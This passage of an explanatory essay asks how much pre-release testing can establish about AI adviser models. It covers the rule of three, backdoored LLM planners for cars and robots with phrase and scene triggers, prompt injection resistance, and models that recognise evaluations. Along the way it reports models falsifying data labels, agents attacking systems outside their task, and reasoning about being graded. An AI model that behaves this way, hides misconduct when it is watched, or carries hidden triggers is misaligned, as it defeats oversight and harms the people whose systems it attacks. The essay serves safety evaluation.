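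VLAConf also remained accurate when Huang and colleagues changed the camera, lighting or layout, but they first refitted the two numbers on labelled attempts from each altered set of tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that the robot would recognise its own mistakes in a new setting without labelled attempts.

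## What testing can establish about an adviser model

An agent that can't recognise bad advice might still rely on an adviser that has been thoroughly tested beforehand. Developers already run many tests before they release a model. Sceptics argue that even a long clean record supports trust only in the situations tested, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

### Three thousand clean decisions

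Suppose an adviser gives bad advice with probability p, and testers check n independent decisions from the situations in which the agent will use it. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

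p ≈ 3/n

If an adviser model has no failures in n test decisions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 decisions without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that takes advice 100 times per episode would get some bad advice in almost 10% of its episodes. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million decisions without a failure. If a person needs ten seconds to check each one, that is about four years of full-time work. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

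The decisions also have to be independent. If 3,000 decisions come from 30 episodes, each in a different room, and the adviser's mistakes depend on the room, the testers have sampled only 30 rooms, and the adviser could still fail in about one room in ten.

Small tests can easily miss rare problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of only 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsification. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to detect the problem in that model.

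### A learner that moves away from the test

Like the guarantee from conformal prediction, the 3/n limit applies only to the mix of situations that the testers sampled, and an agent changes that mix as it learns. Suppose the adviser is always wrong in one kind of state, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the states that the testers draw from. A test of 3,000 decisions has a 74% chance of including no such state. If the agent later spends a fifth of its time in such states, 20% of the advice it gets is bad, 200 times the test's limit of 0.1%.

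The limit can be repaired if the agent visits no state more than C times as often as the test did:

failure rate in use ≤ 3C/n

This is the same kind of ratio as in the jump-starting guarantee, and it fails in the same way for states that the test could never have included. In the example, C is 2,000, so the formula gives a limit of 200%, which rules nothing out. The problem is worse for a judge of success, because training can steer the agent towards the judge's mistakes.

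OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 that a clean result in one setting may not hold in another. In July, agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest problems in the same collection, with a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. But when the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra other simulated cybersecurity problems, with internet access apparently left on by accident, it attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, so these results may overstate how often it would attack real targets.

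### Hidden triggers

The rule of three assumes that failures occur at random, which is false if somebody has chosen when they will happen. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. If no test situation contains the trigger, testers won't see this behaviour however many decisions they check.

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, studied backdoors in language models that make decisions for cars and household robots. They assumed that an attacker fine-tunes a model for one of these jobs and publishes it online, where people adopt it because it does well on ordinary tests. They used GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 in two sets of driving scenes and a simulated home. The planted behaviours were making a wrong lane change, driving into an obstacle and putting a knife on a bed.

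Some triggers were unusual phrases in the model's input. Others were situations in the scene, such as a particular object at the roadside, which an attacker could arrange without access to the running system. The table shows the driving results for GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Correct on ordinary scenes, HighwayEnv | Correct on ordinary scenes, nuScenes | Trigger works, HighwayEnv | Trigger works, nuScenes |
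|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 48% | | |
| Honest fine-tuning | 100% | 72% | | |
| Backdoor with phrase trigger | 99% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor with scene trigger | 78% | 64% | 95% | 78% |

Phrase triggers worked every time for all three models. Scene triggers worked 78% of the time on average, ranging from 36% to 100% depending on the model and the driving test. The paper's abstract gives a narrower range, from above 65% up to 90%. A third kind of trigger was planted in a database that the model consulted. On nuScenes it worked only 35.5% of the time because the system usually didn't retrieve the planted entry, though it worked every time the entry was retrieved.

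Testing accuracy on ordinary nuScenes scenes would have given a user no reason to avoid the model with the phrase trigger. Scene triggers left more evidence. They lowered GPT-3.5's ordinary accuracy on HighwayEnv by 22 points compared with fine-tuning without a backdoor, and the backdoors activated in 2% to 42% of scenes that only resembled the trigger. A careful tester might notice this, but a user who compared the model only with the original GPT-3.5 would still see an improvement.

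Jiao and colleagues filtered the input by removing the words that looked most out of place. This cut the success rate of phrase triggers from 100% to 24%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 74% to 64% and took nearly eight times as long. Scene triggers still worked 76% of the time because they contain no odd words to remove.

These are old models, and the attack requires control over the fine-tuning. A team can prevent this attack by fine-tuning an adviser on its own data, but it takes the risk the study describes if it downloads a ready-made adviser because of its good test scores.

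### Content that misleads the model

An attacker can also change what the model observes without altering the model itself. The drops in performance under new camera angles and layouts came from changes that weren't designed to cause failures, and deliberate changes can do more damage. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes attacks in which small patches in the camera's view reduced VLAs' task success by up to 100%, both in simulation and on physical robots. It also describes attacks in which false signals to a robot's visual sensors made perception fail completely. The 100% figure is the worst result, not a typical one, but it matters if an attacker can choose the conditions that produce it.

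The survey also gives average success rates for seven VLAs on four manipulation tasks, from 12.4% on the easiest to 0.5% on the hardest. Rates that low may reflect the models' general weakness as much as their vulnerability to attack.

Language agents face a similar problem called prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to redirect the agent. Developers have made measurable progress against it. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

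The two kinds of figure are more compatible than they look. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 0.6% would give an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures. An adviser that fails in one scene in a million is very reliable if scenes arrive at random, but not if an opponent can find that scene and recreate it.

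### A model that recognises the test

Test results can also be misleading without any attacker, if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", and they usually measure it by how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and that this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant only to improve o3's capabilities. This stretch came before any safety training and included no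 alignment tests. On capability tests, the remarks stayed at zero.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also studied a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. In a test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between that stretch of training and the model's release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about being graded or monitored. They were still working on a way to tell which had happened.

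Newer models mention being tested more often. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Because of these remarks and the short time available for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports significantly more of these remarks than in earlier models.

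Counting a model's remarks about being tested probably underestimates how often it recognizes a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) notes that the model does not always say when it is aware of being tested. Such remarks became less frequent with Claude Opus 4.6, but according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

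How much test recognition weakens the 3/n limit depends on how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Suppose an adviser passes all 3,000 trials and mentions the test in 41% of them. If the testers discard those, about 1,770 trials remain, and the limit rises only from 1 to 1.7 failures per 1,000 trials. But this assumes that the model mentions the test whenever it recognises one, and that the remaining trials are typical. If the model recognised all 3,000 trials as tests, the result would show only how it behaves when it recognises a test.

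Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested often changes a model's behavior little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged the effects in that model to be modest. All of these measurements come from language models, so they matter most for an LLM that reasons in writing before it gives advice. They don't show whether a VLA, or a VLM that grades videos of robots, reacts to tests at all.

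### Testing during use

Supporters of testing can answer several of these objections by continuing to test after the adviser goes into use. In staged deployment, a developer starts with a few closely watched uses and expands if they go well. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before its staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Monitoring software could alert a person, who could stop the work. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public release, which is useful but isn't a measured reduction in harm.

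Each stage samples real situations, so the 3/n limit applies to the right mix as long as the next stage resembles the last. But expanding quickly is still risky. After n clean decisions, the failure rate may be as high as 3/n, so a next stage with ten times as many decisions could bring about 30 failures:

10n · 3/n = 30

If the next stage is only twice as large, the figure is 6. The figure doesn't depend on n, so a longer record doesn't reduce the number of failures that could follow a tenfold expansion. Staged deployment therefore suits advice whose failures people can notice and undo.

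A safer option is to replay real tasks in simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra redo that turn with simulated tools. A second model tried to pick the real version from each pair and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfect. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times on the same tasks. It flagged neither model at the highest severity level. By the rule of three, Astra's rate of misbehaviour at that level on these tasks is at most about 1 in 18,000, assuming the monitor would have caught every case.

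Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the replays, while such remarks appeared in 0.76% of the original conversations. Leaving out the tasks where either model made such remarks barely changed the comparison. A more basic limitation is that the conversations came from earlier use of several models, so the replays show what Astra would do next in those situations but not which situations its own choices would lead to over a long project. OpenAI also warns that use inside the company differs from use outside it.

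For a reinforcement learning agent, the equivalent is to keep checking advice in the states that the current policy visits. This addresses the problem that a learning agent moves into states the original test didn't cover. But as with recalibration, somebody has to label new decisions after every large change in the policy, because the count of error-free decisions starts again from zero.

### Looking inside the model

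Interpretability research tries to find out what a model represents internally, which could reveal things that its behaviour and written reasoning don't. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for evaluation awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the difference in internal activity between prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an evaluator. This gave them a direction, and they measured how far the activity from other prompts lay along it.

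At each model's best layer, this measure correctly ranked a random pair of test and ordinary prompts more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of the test, and the measure barely predicted which answers would mention the test (the correlation stayed below 0.19). But pushing a model's activity along the direction made it mention tests more often, so the direction has some causal effect on what the model writes.

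These results support the view that written reasoning is an incomplete guide, but they are weaker evidence that the models detected that they were being tested. The ordinary prompts came from real conversations and the test prompts came from an honesty benchmark, so the measure may partly reflect differences in style or subject.

Researchers have also used interpretability to change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The result is promising, but the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, and finding an unknown flaw is harder. Outside testers often can't try, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need access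 to the internals of the models they assess.

### Proofs for small networks

A formal proof avoids the 3/n limit because it covers even inputs that nobody would think to test. It also holds whether or not the network can recognise a test. Its usefulness depends on how large a network it can cover and what it can prove about that network.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between programs that verify neural networks. One of its standard problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, such as one aircraft's position relative to another. The programs have about two minutes to answer each of 186 questions about these networks.

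The problems most relevant to control involve networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that certify whether a system is safe. The verifier has to prove that the certificate is right everywhere in a bounded space of two to six dimensions, and that a system that starts in a safe state stays in one. A shield needs this kind of guarantee, which covers states the learner has never visited.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
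|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays safe from every state the certificate accepts |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice meets set rules across ranges of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
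| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't change an image's label |

The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as a language model with 7 billion. The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The contest's transformer problem uses networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

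The properties are also narrow. One set of problems involves checking whether an indoor robot's image classifier keeps giving the right answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In the tests that so many VLAs failed, the camera moved by up to 75 degrees. The problems that come closest to checking language use the sentence classifier, one version of which detects whether somebody is asking a chatbot if it is a robot. But a much larger language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that processes those numbers.

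Verification programs can have faults too. In the main part of the contest, three of the seven programs gave answers that were wrong or lacked the required evidence. One gave 55 such answers, another five and the third two. Kaulen and colleagues also found that rounding errors could make the same network give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so an input that broke a rule on one machine might not break it on another. The winning program settled 2,575 problems with no recorded errors, which makes it a good tool for checking a small controller or filter placed around an adviser, but not for checking the adviser itself.
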